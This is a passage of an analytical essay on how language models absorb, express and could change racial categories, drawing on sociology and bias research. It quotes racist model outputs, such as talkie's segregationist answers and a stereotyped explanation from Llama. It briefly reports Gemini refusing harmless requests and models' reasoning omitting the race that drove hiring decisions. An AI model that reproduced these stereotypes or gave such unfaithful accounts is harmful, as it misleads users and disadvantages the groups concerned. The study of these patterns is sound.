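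Finally, in Devine's account, beliefs acquired later compete with the stereotype but leave the underlying knowledge in place. Post-training may instead change the base model's associations themselves, or how the model interprets a cue, as it seems to have done with "black" in Llama 3.

### Colour-blindness in people and in models

Hofmann and colleagues prefer to compare the models with American society. Before the civil rights movement, many white Americans expressed racist views openly. Afterwards such talk became unacceptable, but unequal treatment continued in subtler forms, often alongside claims not to see colour. Bonilla-Silva calls this colour-blind racism. On this view, models that praise African Americans when asked about them but penalise their dialect have reproduced the country's inconsistency. When asked directly, the models expressed attitudes similar to those Americans expressed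 after the civil rights movement, but the covert attitudes in their responses to the dialect resembled those from before it.

This describes the pattern well, but the causes differ. People who avoid mentioning race usually have a reason, such as fear of seeming prejudiced or an interest in keeping an advantage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such motives have no clear counterpart in the way a model interprets "black". A developer does have something to gain from a model that seems unprejudiced, as Anthropic's remark about embarrassing jokes shows. But then the company is concerned about appearances, not the speaker who avoids the subject, as happens with people.

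People who claim not to see colour generally do see it. Llama 3, however, apparently failed to treat "black" as a racial word when the context was unclear, which is closer to not recognising race than to politely ignoring it. The refusals that Arnold and colleagues observed are more like what people do, because those models gave race as their reason for declining to judge a Black reporter.

Critics of colour-blindness argue that people must notice race to treat others fairly, while its defenders think people should ignore it. The experiments on models support each side in a different situation. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model represent race more strongly, because it had missed a racial meaning and so had not applied what it had learned about bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias to under 2.5% by neutralising information about race, because their models had recognised the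 candidates' race and used it. A developer would therefore need to find out whether a model is overlooking race or relying on it before choosing a remedy. Neither study tested a remedy for dialect, where the penalties are largest.

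## What difference does it make that a model has no racial identity of its own?

Omi and Winant wrote that people learn their own racial identity along with the rules of racial classification. A language model has no body, parents or birth certificate by which anyone could classify it, so it learns rules that don't apply to it. Having a racial identity means that a person learns about race from one position, has something to gain or lose from how society treats each group, and faces judgement for remarks about race.

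*What Is Racial Domination?* (Desmond and Emirbayer 2009) recounts how Susie Phipps applied for a passport and saw on her birth certificate that Louisiana considered her black. She already knew the racial categories, but not that the state had placed her in this one, and it mattered enough for her to sue. Desmond and Emirbayer argue that other people impose race on a person, but that people also perform it through speech, gestures and tastes. In their example, a Jamaican American couple adopts a baby girl born to Chinese parents. She may enjoy Jamaican food and books and consider herself Jamaican, but other Americans will classify her as Asian. A model can imitate the performance, for instance by writing in a dialect, but it can stop in its next reply and nobody will hold it to that racial category.

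### "Categorizing the categorizer"

Whitehead's study of a race-training workshop shows how a speaker's own race affects what they can comfortably say. The organisers filmed the one-day workshop in 2001. Six white participants and five participants of colour met in separate groups in the morning, each with two facilitators, and everyone met together in the afternoon. Whitehead chose this setting because the participants had to talk openly about race while trying not to sound racist.

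If a ten-year-old calls someone "old", a listener needs to know the speaker's age to work out what "old" means. The sociologist Harvey Sacks called this "categorizing the categorizer", and Whitehead extends the idea to race. If a white speaker explains a Black man's behaviour by mentioning the man's race, listeners may attribute the remark to the speaker's being white and discount it as biased. But listeners may also object if a speaker ignores race when it plainly matters.

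Whitehead identifies three ways participants handled this, one of which was to generalise. Sammy, who was white, disagreed with another participant's account of white privilege. He said he would lack privileges in some big-city neighbourhoods, and listed Hispanic, African American and Asian ones, ending with "whatever the case may be". The list turned his complaint into one about segregated neighbourhoods in general. Lupe, a Latina, agreed with Sammy about getting to know people as individuals, and used a similar list to avoid seeming to direct the advice at white people.

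Speakers could also localise race, confining it to one incident. Megan, a white woman describing her father's bad experience with someone, inserted "in this case particularly" before "an African American person". Darlene, a Black woman from Jamaica, began a story about a rude customer with "this woman", then changed it to "this African American woman". By correcting herself, she presented the customer's race as a detail relevant to this particular story.

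Finally, they could allude to race without stating it. A Black facilitator who had just been talking about growing up as a Black man described a bank manager who suspected him of opening a fraudulent account. The facilitator said he had no idea why. He never mentioned the manager's race or accused him of racism, so his listeners had to use their own racial common sense to supply the explanation.

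All these speakers were trying not to explain people's behavior by race. But each had to consider how the remark would sound from someone of the speaker's race, which kept race relevant. Whitehead concludes that people can reproduce racial categories in this way even if they are not personally committed to them. The evidence consists of excerpts from one workshop with strong anti-racist norms, so it shows how the process works but gives little indication of how common it is. Whitehead points out that speakers at a Ku Klux Klan meeting would not face pressure from such norms.

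### Judging a speaker without a race

A model can produce all three kinds of wording because people write this way too. But the workshop participants also used the speaker's race to interpret the wording. Sammy's list helped him deny that white people were especially privileged, while Lupe's kept her agreement from sounding like criticism of white people. The same list in a model's answer does neither, because the model has no race and readers cannot ask what someone of its race would gain by giving it.

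Users can still call an answer racist, and they may explain it by the company or country that produced the model. This resembles categorizing the categorizer, except that users are categorizing the developer. The model has no reputation to protect among neighbours or colleagues.

Ratings in post-training partly substitute for this accountability. In both cases somebody compares a remark with a norm, and disapproval makes similar remarks less likely. But a rater judges the wording of an answer, while the people in the workshop judged a remark together with the person who made it. Megan and Darlene could also see their listeners and adjusted their sentences for them as they spoke. A developer collects ratings before most users try the model, and a user's later objection will change the model itself only if the developer trains on it.

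Ratings may also do more to discourage talk about race than to improve it. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don't Talk About That*, had models write stories in Swedish and English, and found that safety measures may treat discussion of identity itself as inappropriate. In the workshop, that would also have been a failure, because a listener who refused to think about race could not have understood the story about the bank.

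Accountability usually includes giving reasons, which models can produce when prompted. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports how models explained the mix of people in their stories. Llama 3.1 70B had written about many Asian and Pacific Islander characters in personal-care jobs, and its explanation was that "many Asian cultures place a strong emphasis on beauty, skincare, and fashion". Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an "unconscious association" between Asian cultures and jobs such as nail care.

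Llama's explanation repeats the racial common sense it is supposed to account for. A person who offered it in Whitehead's workshop would soon have been asked where the idea came from. Neither answer is good evidence of what caused the pattern. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models' written reasoning did not mention the candidate's race or gender, even when changing these had changed the decision.

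### Speaking as a member of a group

A child learns one combination of racial rules from one position in society, whereas a model learns from millions of writers and can imitate many of them. This has led some researchers and companies to use models in place of human survey participants. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested how well such imitations match what members of a group say about themselves.

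The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4, to answer questions from the perspective of members of 16 groups living in America. Some groups were defined by race, such as Black, White and Asian people, some by race and gender together, and others by gender, age or disability. The researchers also recruited 3,200 people. Members of each group answered the questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. For each question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source and used six measures to judge whether a model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. Some measures compared wording or embeddings, and others compared positions on a five-point scale.

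The clearest racial result came when models were asked to answer, as a White person, what it is like to be White in American society today. Their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). On political questions, this happened in only 15 of 48 comparisons. The models' answers as Black and Asian people showed no comparably consistent tendency, so the study does not support a general claim that models describe racial minorities as outsiders see them. The assigned identity made very little difference when models judged whether a message was offensive.

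Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because authors seldom state their race in what they write. The phrase "a white person" is more likely to come from someone writing about white people than from a white person writing about everyday life. If so, a model asked to speak for a group draws on writing by people who mention the group by name. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Authors' names often appear beside their own words, so using a name may lead a model to draw on more first-hand writing.

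All four models' answers also varied much less than people's, on every question and nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the text became nonsensical but still had a narrower range of meaning than people's answers. Some of the variation that remained was caricature, with GPT-4 opening answers as a Black woman with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and answers as a White man with "Hey buddy".

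Post-training is a more likely cause of the loss of variety than pretraining. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to pretraining because, in their view, it rewards a model for giving the most likely answer. But pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus, so a well-trained base model would keep the variety in that corpus, including rare opinions. The researchers also suspect post-training in the two GPT models, whose answers varied least. They tested no base models, so their experiment cannot show which stage caused the loss. All four of their models date from 2023, and current models may do better.

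Even a perfect imitation of a standpoint would differ from having one. A Black woman who has had trouble renting a flat can compare what she reads about landlords with what happened to her, and the experience also affects her other beliefs. A model can write her account and then the landlord's without being committed to either when it writes a third.

### The characters that models invent

A model might still favour one group's point of view when nobody assigns it an identity. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories about Americans from five models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0, between August and November 2023. They describe the study in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a later version of *Laissez-Faire Harms*. The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers estimated each character's race from their first name.

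Between 71% and 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the subject. This is close to the highest figure the method could produce. In the records the researchers used, 88% of people called John are White, so a model that named every character John would score 88%.

Half the prompts added a difference in power, such as a star student helping a struggling one. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the classroom stories.

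| Name | No difference in power | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |

Maria was the struggling student in nearly one in five of the 75,000 stories that had both a struggling student and a star student. She was the struggling student 37 times as often as she was the star. In one story by Claude 2.0, she has recently moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her. Priya was an exception in the classroom stories, but in the workplace stories she was the subordinate character 490 times and never the dominant one.

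*Nature Communications* published a version of this study in 2026, but the stories date from 2023. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found a related pattern in stories about South Africans, using prompts that supplied the characters' names. Four models tended to place characters with Black African names in or near townships and to define them by what they had to overcome, while they defined white characters by where they were going in life. The portraits were sympathetic, as they were of Maria, but they put the reader in the position of someone who does not share the hardship.

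Later tests with a different method produced a very different mix of people. *Generating the Modal Worker* had four models fill in a form about an imaginary American worker, including the worker's ethnicity. Compared with labour statistics, White workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. White workers were under-represented partly because the models rarely labelled a Hispanic worker White as well, but that cannot explain the surplus of Asian workers. The mix also depended heavily on the job. Gemini 2.5, for example, made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

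Both studies tested GPT-4, so a change of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A form with an ethnicity field makes race explicit, which may bring out what a model learned about diversity in post-training. In a story, race is implicit in the names the model chooses, and those choices may still follow patterns in the corpus. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one current model both tasks.

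In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied six newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. When prompts required the models to state a character's race, religion and sexual orientation, the mix of characters was far from that of the population. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, when chance would give about 0.03 at most. The score combines the three traits, so it does not show which racial groups appeared too often. The researchers could not score race when prompts didn't ask for it, because they counted only explicit statements and ignored names.

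### Does an assistant have a position of its own?

The comparison with a crowd of writers suits a base model better than an assistant. Developers train an assistant to keep a fairly consistent character, and it normally writes in standard English. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with different racial identities, cites critics who argue that people imagine and depict AI systems as white by default. On this view, an assistant's voice gives it a social position. Readers can infer race from a voice without seeing a face, as many of Obasogie's blind respondents did. The 19 models in Törnberg's study also rated African American English as less professional, as a person who took standard English for granted might.

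Models can even appear loyal to a group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of those with post-training, produced text that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others. But "we" in a corpus may refer to a church, a football club or a nation, and a base model continues the sentence as a member of any of these groups might. It can therefore reproduce group favouritism without belonging to a group. Because the bias was more widespread in base models, which have no settled character, an assistant's character is unlikely to be its source.

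If assistants spoke from a white position, their answers when prompted to respond as a White person should sound like those of white people. Wang and colleagues found that they sounded more like outsiders' imitations of white people. This is evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive, because the word "White" in the prompt may have changed the voice. A better test would leave the identity out of the prompt and compare an assistant's ordinary answers with those of people from each racial group.

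Different models also have different defaults. *Stereotypically Yours* compared how aggressive three small models made companions of each race. Their scores for an Indigenous companion were within 5 points of one another, but their scores for a White companion ranged from 76 to 97, mostly because of one model, Ministral-14B. The models had apparently absorbed similar stereotypes of minorities but no shared idea of how a White companion should behave. When Zheng and colleagues asked each of their six models for 30 American chief executives, between 77% and 100% were women, compared with 33% of real ones. If the models had simply defaulted to the dominant group, most would have been men.

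As critics argue, an assistant's voice can favour some readers, because people who already write in standard English have less to adjust to. They have this advantage whether or not the assistant has a race. The voice is therefore part of a social order, as the language of a school or court can be, but the model does not live within that order.

### Having something to lose

Structural theories of racism, such as Bonilla-Silva's, explain racial ideas partly by the interests they serve. White homeowners may benefit from segregation whatever they think of their Black neighbours, and this gives them a reason to see it as natural. A model has no such interest, because it owns no house, has no children at the local school, and would lose nothing if the wealth gap between Black and white Americans closed.

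Training might create something closer to an interest. If a developer rewarded a model for every advertisement that users clicked, and the model got more clicks by sorting people according to proxies for race, training would strengthen the sorting. The reward is for clicks, so the model would sort people by shoe size if that worked better, but the same is true of some people who profit from racial divisions. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose work Whitehead discusses, argued that those who control valuable resources often use social categories to solve organisational problems, and that other people then acquire a stake in the result. An employer in this account need not care about race for its own sake. But unlike the model, the employer belongs to one of the categories and can gain or lose as a member of it.

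Whitehead's findings show that people don't need a stake in a racial order to do one part of the work of reproducing it, which is keeping racial categories in use. People in the workshop helped to do this just by anticipating how others would apply the categories. Desmond and Emirbayer similarly object that structural accounts often treat race as a label already attached to people and overlook how people create, reproduce and resist it. A model can therefore help to reproduce a racial order without benefiting from it, as a form or a textbook can.

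Interests are still needed to explain why some people build and defend that order. With a model, those interests belong to the people and companies that train it, sell it or act on its answers. A landlord who uses a model to choose tenants can profit from its racial associations without sharing them, or even knowing about them, while the applicants it ranks lower have to look for housing elsewhere.

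## Can a model's picture of race be contested and changed, as a society's can?

People contest how language models treat race, and developers change their models in response, but a trained model takes no part in the contest. In Omi and Winant's account, racial meanings change because people fight over them, and the same people then use the new meanings in their daily lives. A model keeps the picture of race it acquired in training until its developer retrains or replaces it.

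### Why talking to a model does not change it

What a model has learned is in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting them when they release the model. After that, the model's probability for each possible next word depends on two things:

probability of the next word = f(weights, context)

The context is the text the model is working from, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Only the context changes during a conversation. If a user explains why a word for some group is insulting, the model may avoid the word for the rest of the conversation, but it will start the next one with the same weights and habits. Some assistants keep notes about a user, which the software adds to the context of that user's later conversations.

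When young people of Asian descent in Britain began to call themselves "black", those who accepted the usage remembered it and repeated it to others. A model released before then could have followed the usage once a user explained it, but each new user would have had to explain it again. The usage would have entered the weights only if enough people wrote that way and a developer then trained on their text.

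### A century of American text

Researchers can see change by comparing models trained on text from different periods. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017, published in *PNAS* in 2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used a separate set of word embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. Each set came from books and other writing of that decade, most of it American.

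The researchers represented Asian and White people by averaging the vectors of 20 typical surnames for each group. For each adjective, they then compared two distances:

Asian association = distance to the White average − distance to the Asian average

If "barbaric" were at a distance of 1.25 from the White surnames and 1.10 from the Asian ones (both figures are invented), its score would be the difference, 0.15, meaning it is closer to the Asian names.

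In 1910, the ten adjectives most strongly associated with Asians included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". The 1950 list was still hostile, with "venomous", "predatory" and "disobedient". By 1990 the list included "passive", "inhibited", "complacent" and "sensitive", which are closer to the later American stereotype of Asians as quiet and compliant. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the rank of any single word, because embeddings are noisy, but the change in the lists as a whole is clear.

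They also measured how well the adjectives' scores in one decade predicted those in another. The pattern shifted in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. The first shift coincided with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the second came as a generation born in the United States was growing up. Omi and Winant would expect a shift in the 1960s, when political movements were changing the law on race. But words for outsiders steadily lost their Asian association across the century, even when few Chinese people were arriving, so immigration alone cannot explain the trend. The study was exploratory and did not test what caused either shift.

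The surnames also limit the results. Most of the Asian ones were Chinese, and a book from 1910 that mentions a Mr Wong may be about a man in Shanghai rather than a Chinese American. The study is the best-known measurement of how racial associations changed, but it leaves out Black Americans, the group that Omi and Winant discuss most, because its method produced nearly identical lists of surnames for Black and White Americans.

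In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) gave three modern language models further training on bestselling novels, making a separate version of each model for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then had each version complete sentences about people in various roles. When Llama 3 70B described a mathematician, the character was Black in 28% of completions from the version trained on 1950s novels and 6% from the version trained on 2010s novels. The researchers link the fall to the scarcity of Black scientists in recent literature.

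The other figures suggest a different explanation. Each decade had only 50 completions, so the fall was from 14 Black mathematicians to 3. White mathematicians fell from 10 to 5, and Asian ones rose from 1 to 4. In total, completions that placed the mathematician in one of these groups fell by about half, from 25 to 12. Bestsellers of the 1950s are also unlikely to have had more Black mathematicians than white ones. Writers probably mentioned race more often when a character was Black, the same habit that makes whiteness the unstated default in captions. The models had also learned from modern text first, so some of what they wrote about the 1950s may have come from later decades.

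### Models that stop in the past

Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove what it learned in training about later events, so researchers have begun to train models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. The largest described so far is talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

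Talkie's answers about race are often openly segregationist. For the critique *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It said it would not, and that "Black professors should be confined to black pupils". In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete a sentence about interracial marriage. It called such marriages "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This was one of 12 moral questions, and talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them.

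These opinions on race probably come from talkie's main corpus, since its developers don't describe teaching it such views in post-training. They used material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias to train it to answer questions, then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate how well it followed instructions and to converse with it. Claude's involvement may have altered how talkie expresses its views.

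Models of other periods and languages show similar inheritance:

- Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875. On a map of 50 terms, "progress" fell near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a modern model it fell near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".
- *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small version produced the period's stock figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic report and invented the statistics. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.
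- *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of Classical Chinese, reports that it reproduces its sources' views on ethnicity and social hierarchy.

The Polish comparison is the most useful for judging the others, though it rests on very few samples. The first prompt used a phrase from hostile columnists of the time, so the result shows that the model can continue such a column, but not how often it would raise the subject unprompted. The questions to talkie about mixed marriage and Black professors invite the same kind of answer.

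### A snapshot, and a blurred one

Talkie's corpus covers many decades, although models like it are sometimes taken for voices from a particular year. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Later facts have also leaked in. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, probably from modern introductions and footnotes or from books with the wrong date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such leaks. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the corpus and built the sample answers for post-training almost entirely out of words in the historical sources.

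The choice of texts matters more for race than their dates do. Polay and colleagues argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate talkie's corpus, which leaves out handwritten documents and nearly everything not in English. Its developers have not released the data, so outsiders cannot check how many Black newspapers it contains. A user who reads talkie's answer about Black professors may conclude that everyone in 1930 thought this way, even though many people were then campaigning against segregation.

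Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend keeping the prejudice in a Victorian model. They argue that without its imperial assumptions the model would be useless for studying how those assumptions worked, and that removing them would falsify the record. This is a good argument against rewriting the texts, but it doesn't answer Polay and colleagues' objection that the selection of texts has already distorted the record. Parliamentary and legal texts make up 37% of the documents in TimeCapsule's corpus, so its picture of the empire leans towards the views of the people who governed the empire.

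Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, rather than a sample of what they believed. *Chronologic* (2026) similarly questions whether a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them. It introduces a test in which models must answer as a particular kind of writer, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The same approach could show how much dissent a period model contains. If talkie were asked to answer as the editor of a Black newspaper in 1925 and defended segregated schools, such newspapers were probably missing from its corpus or too few to affect its answers.

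In one respect, talkie resembles a person of its time. People who questioned it about equality often pointed out that its answers endorsed equality in general but described particular groups as unequal. Alcoff found the same contradiction in Western common knowledge about race. Both views can appear in the model's answers because both were in its sources. But a person who notices the contradiction may start to change their mind, as some people of that time did. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so it would go on producing much the same mixture however long it ran.

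Comparing models with different cut-off dates would bring researchers closer to the process of change. The Ranke-4B models already have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of what they produce about race. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cut-offs from 1900 to 2000. They also suggest continuing a 1930 model's training up to 1950 in two versions, one with texts about the Second World War and one without. Researchers could train a similar pair with and without the texts of the civil rights movement, and see which associations changed even without them. The result would show how the movement's writing altered the language that a model learns from, but not how the movement persuaded people.

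### Fighting over models

The struggle over how current models treat race takes place among people, and the best-known episode involved Google's Gemini assistant. In February 2024, users found that Gemini produced Black and Asian faces when they asked for German soldiers of 1943, and women of colour when they asked for American senators of the 1800s. Google suspended Gemini's images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature in late August, with a new image generator.

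Google had been trying to correct image generators' tendency to depict "a person" as a light-skinned Westerner. Its fix applied the same idea about representation to every request, including requests about history. Critics on the right called the images anti-white, while others objected that they hid the racism of the periods they depicted. Within days, public pressure had changed what the product would do for all its users.

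The episode later became part of the case for an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, and defines it to include discrimination by race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

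The order applies only to federal purchases, but a developer that sells one model to everyone may find it easier to adjust that model than to maintain two. The order also takes a side in the argument that Omi and Winant describe. It lists systemic racism among the ideas that make a model less neutral, while sociologists who study systemic racism regard it as a fact about institutions.

Some states have instead legislated against discriminatory AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race and other protected traits. Colorado's legislature passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. In a second executive order, in December 2025, the president criticised the Colorado law, saying it might force models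 to give false results, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

A company could meet both the Illinois rule and the federal order by ensuring that a hiring model ignores race and its proxies. The two diverge when a model produces unequal results by accurately imitating past decisions. The Illinois rule is based on the effect on applicants, while the federal order casts suspicion on adjustments that a developer makes to change such results.

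### Are a developer's rules a racial project?

Google's instruction to show a range of people seems to qualify as a racial project, an effort that ties a view of race to how institutions or resources are organised. It treated race as something pictures should show in variety, and it shaped the images that very many people received. The executive order qualifies more clearly, because it ties a view of race to government contracts. *Situating Questions of Data, Power and Racial Formation* (Shelby and Henne, 2022) introduces a collection of studies in which data can reinforce colour-blind ideologies or help to challenge them. Developers' rules could also reinforce or challenge such ideologies.

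The rules a company sets for its model may not all be racial projects. Many, such as a rule to treat users fairly, are so general that they hardly interpret race at all. A company may also adopt a rule to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, without any view about race. If every such rule counts as a racial project, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of rule from another.

The second reason is the weaker one, because Omi and Winant do not require people to care about race for its own sake, and they count colour-blind policies as racial projects. The first is more serious, but its strength depends on how the developer applies the rule. Somebody still has to decide whether "Treat users fairly" means that a model should ignore an applicant's race or correct for past exclusion. That decision is an interpretation of race, and it also affects who gets a job once an employer uses the model. It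 therefore seems reasonable to call the detailed instructions, training examples and ratings a racial project, and to be more careful about calling the published principles one.

### When model output becomes training text

A model's output can alter the society it learned from. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. The second rating came within minutes, so the effect may not last, and participants knew that talkie was a historical model. Still, such a conversation can change what people believe about the past, and they may repeat those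 beliefs in their own writing.

Models also affect later training data through the decisions they are used to make. If an employer's model rejects applicants who write in African American English, the records of successful employees will include fewer of them, and a later model trained on those records will have less evidence that they do well. If a moderation system removes posts in dialect, the next corpus collected from the web will contain less dialect.

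Developers also train models directly on other models' output, which can pass on habits. In one small example, an earlier version of talkie began to write in listicles, the numbered lists common on today's web, after Claude rated its answers in post-training. It had not learned this style from writers of 1930. A racial association could spread in the same way without anyone intending it.

Repetition can turn a modest imbalance into a large one if each model slightly favours whatever is common. Suppose that 60% of a corpus describes some group in a stereotyped way and 40% does not, and that a model squares these shares before rescaling them:

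new stereotyped share = 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

If the next model learns only from this output, its own output will be 84% stereotyped, and the output of the model after that will be 96% stereotyped. If half of every new corpus is instead the original human text, the stereotyped share of the corpus levels off at 75%, because the human half keeps reintroducing the other descriptions. Real models do not square frequencies, but several post-trained models have given less varied answers than people do, which has a similar effect.

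Experiments support both parts of this example, though not for racial stereotypes in text. Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed models over several generations of training on earlier models' outputs. Performance, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. They also simulated a remedy they call algorithmic reparation, choosing balanced groups of examples for each training step, which reduced the unfairness. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed within a limit when the output was added to the original data.

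The second condition is closer to what happens on the web, where old text mostly remains. Variety will therefore probably decline more slowly than in experiments that discard human writing. The loss could still matter for groups that people have written little about, because model output about them can quickly exceed the human text.

### Do models freeze the views of their time?

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about this in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Social movements introduce new words and ways of describing events, but a model trained earlier will go on using the old ones, a risk they called "value lock". They cited research on Wikipedia during the Black Lives Matter movement, when editors covered new shootings of Black people more quickly and fully and also revisited earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned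 from a less complete record. Bender and her colleagues also argued that retraining was too expensive for developers to do often enough to keep up, and that movements with little press coverage would be under-represented even in newer data.

Developers have since replaced their models more often than this argument assumed, and they can change behaviour between versions by altering instructions or post-training. A model is therefore much faster to revise than a society. Google stopped Gemini from producing images of people within weeks of launching the feature, while Americans' stereotypes of Asian people took decades to change in the books that Garg and colleagues studied.

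Developers can revise a model quickly, but the revision changes only what they target. Newer models described African Americans more favourably when asked directly but still penalised their dialect. Value lock may therefore be a poor description of how models answer questions about race, but a better one of the judgements they make that nobody has thought to check.

Quick revision also leaves out most of what Omi and Winant mean by struggle. The young people in Britain who took up the word "black" didn't need a company's permission, and no official could reverse the change by issuing a new version. A small team can make a model describe a group differently within a month, and another team, a new owner or a government customer can have it changed back just as quickly. Users may never know about either change. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, because the developer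 cannot recall the copies. GPT-2, released in 2019, still gives the same probabilities to the same sentences about race as it did then.
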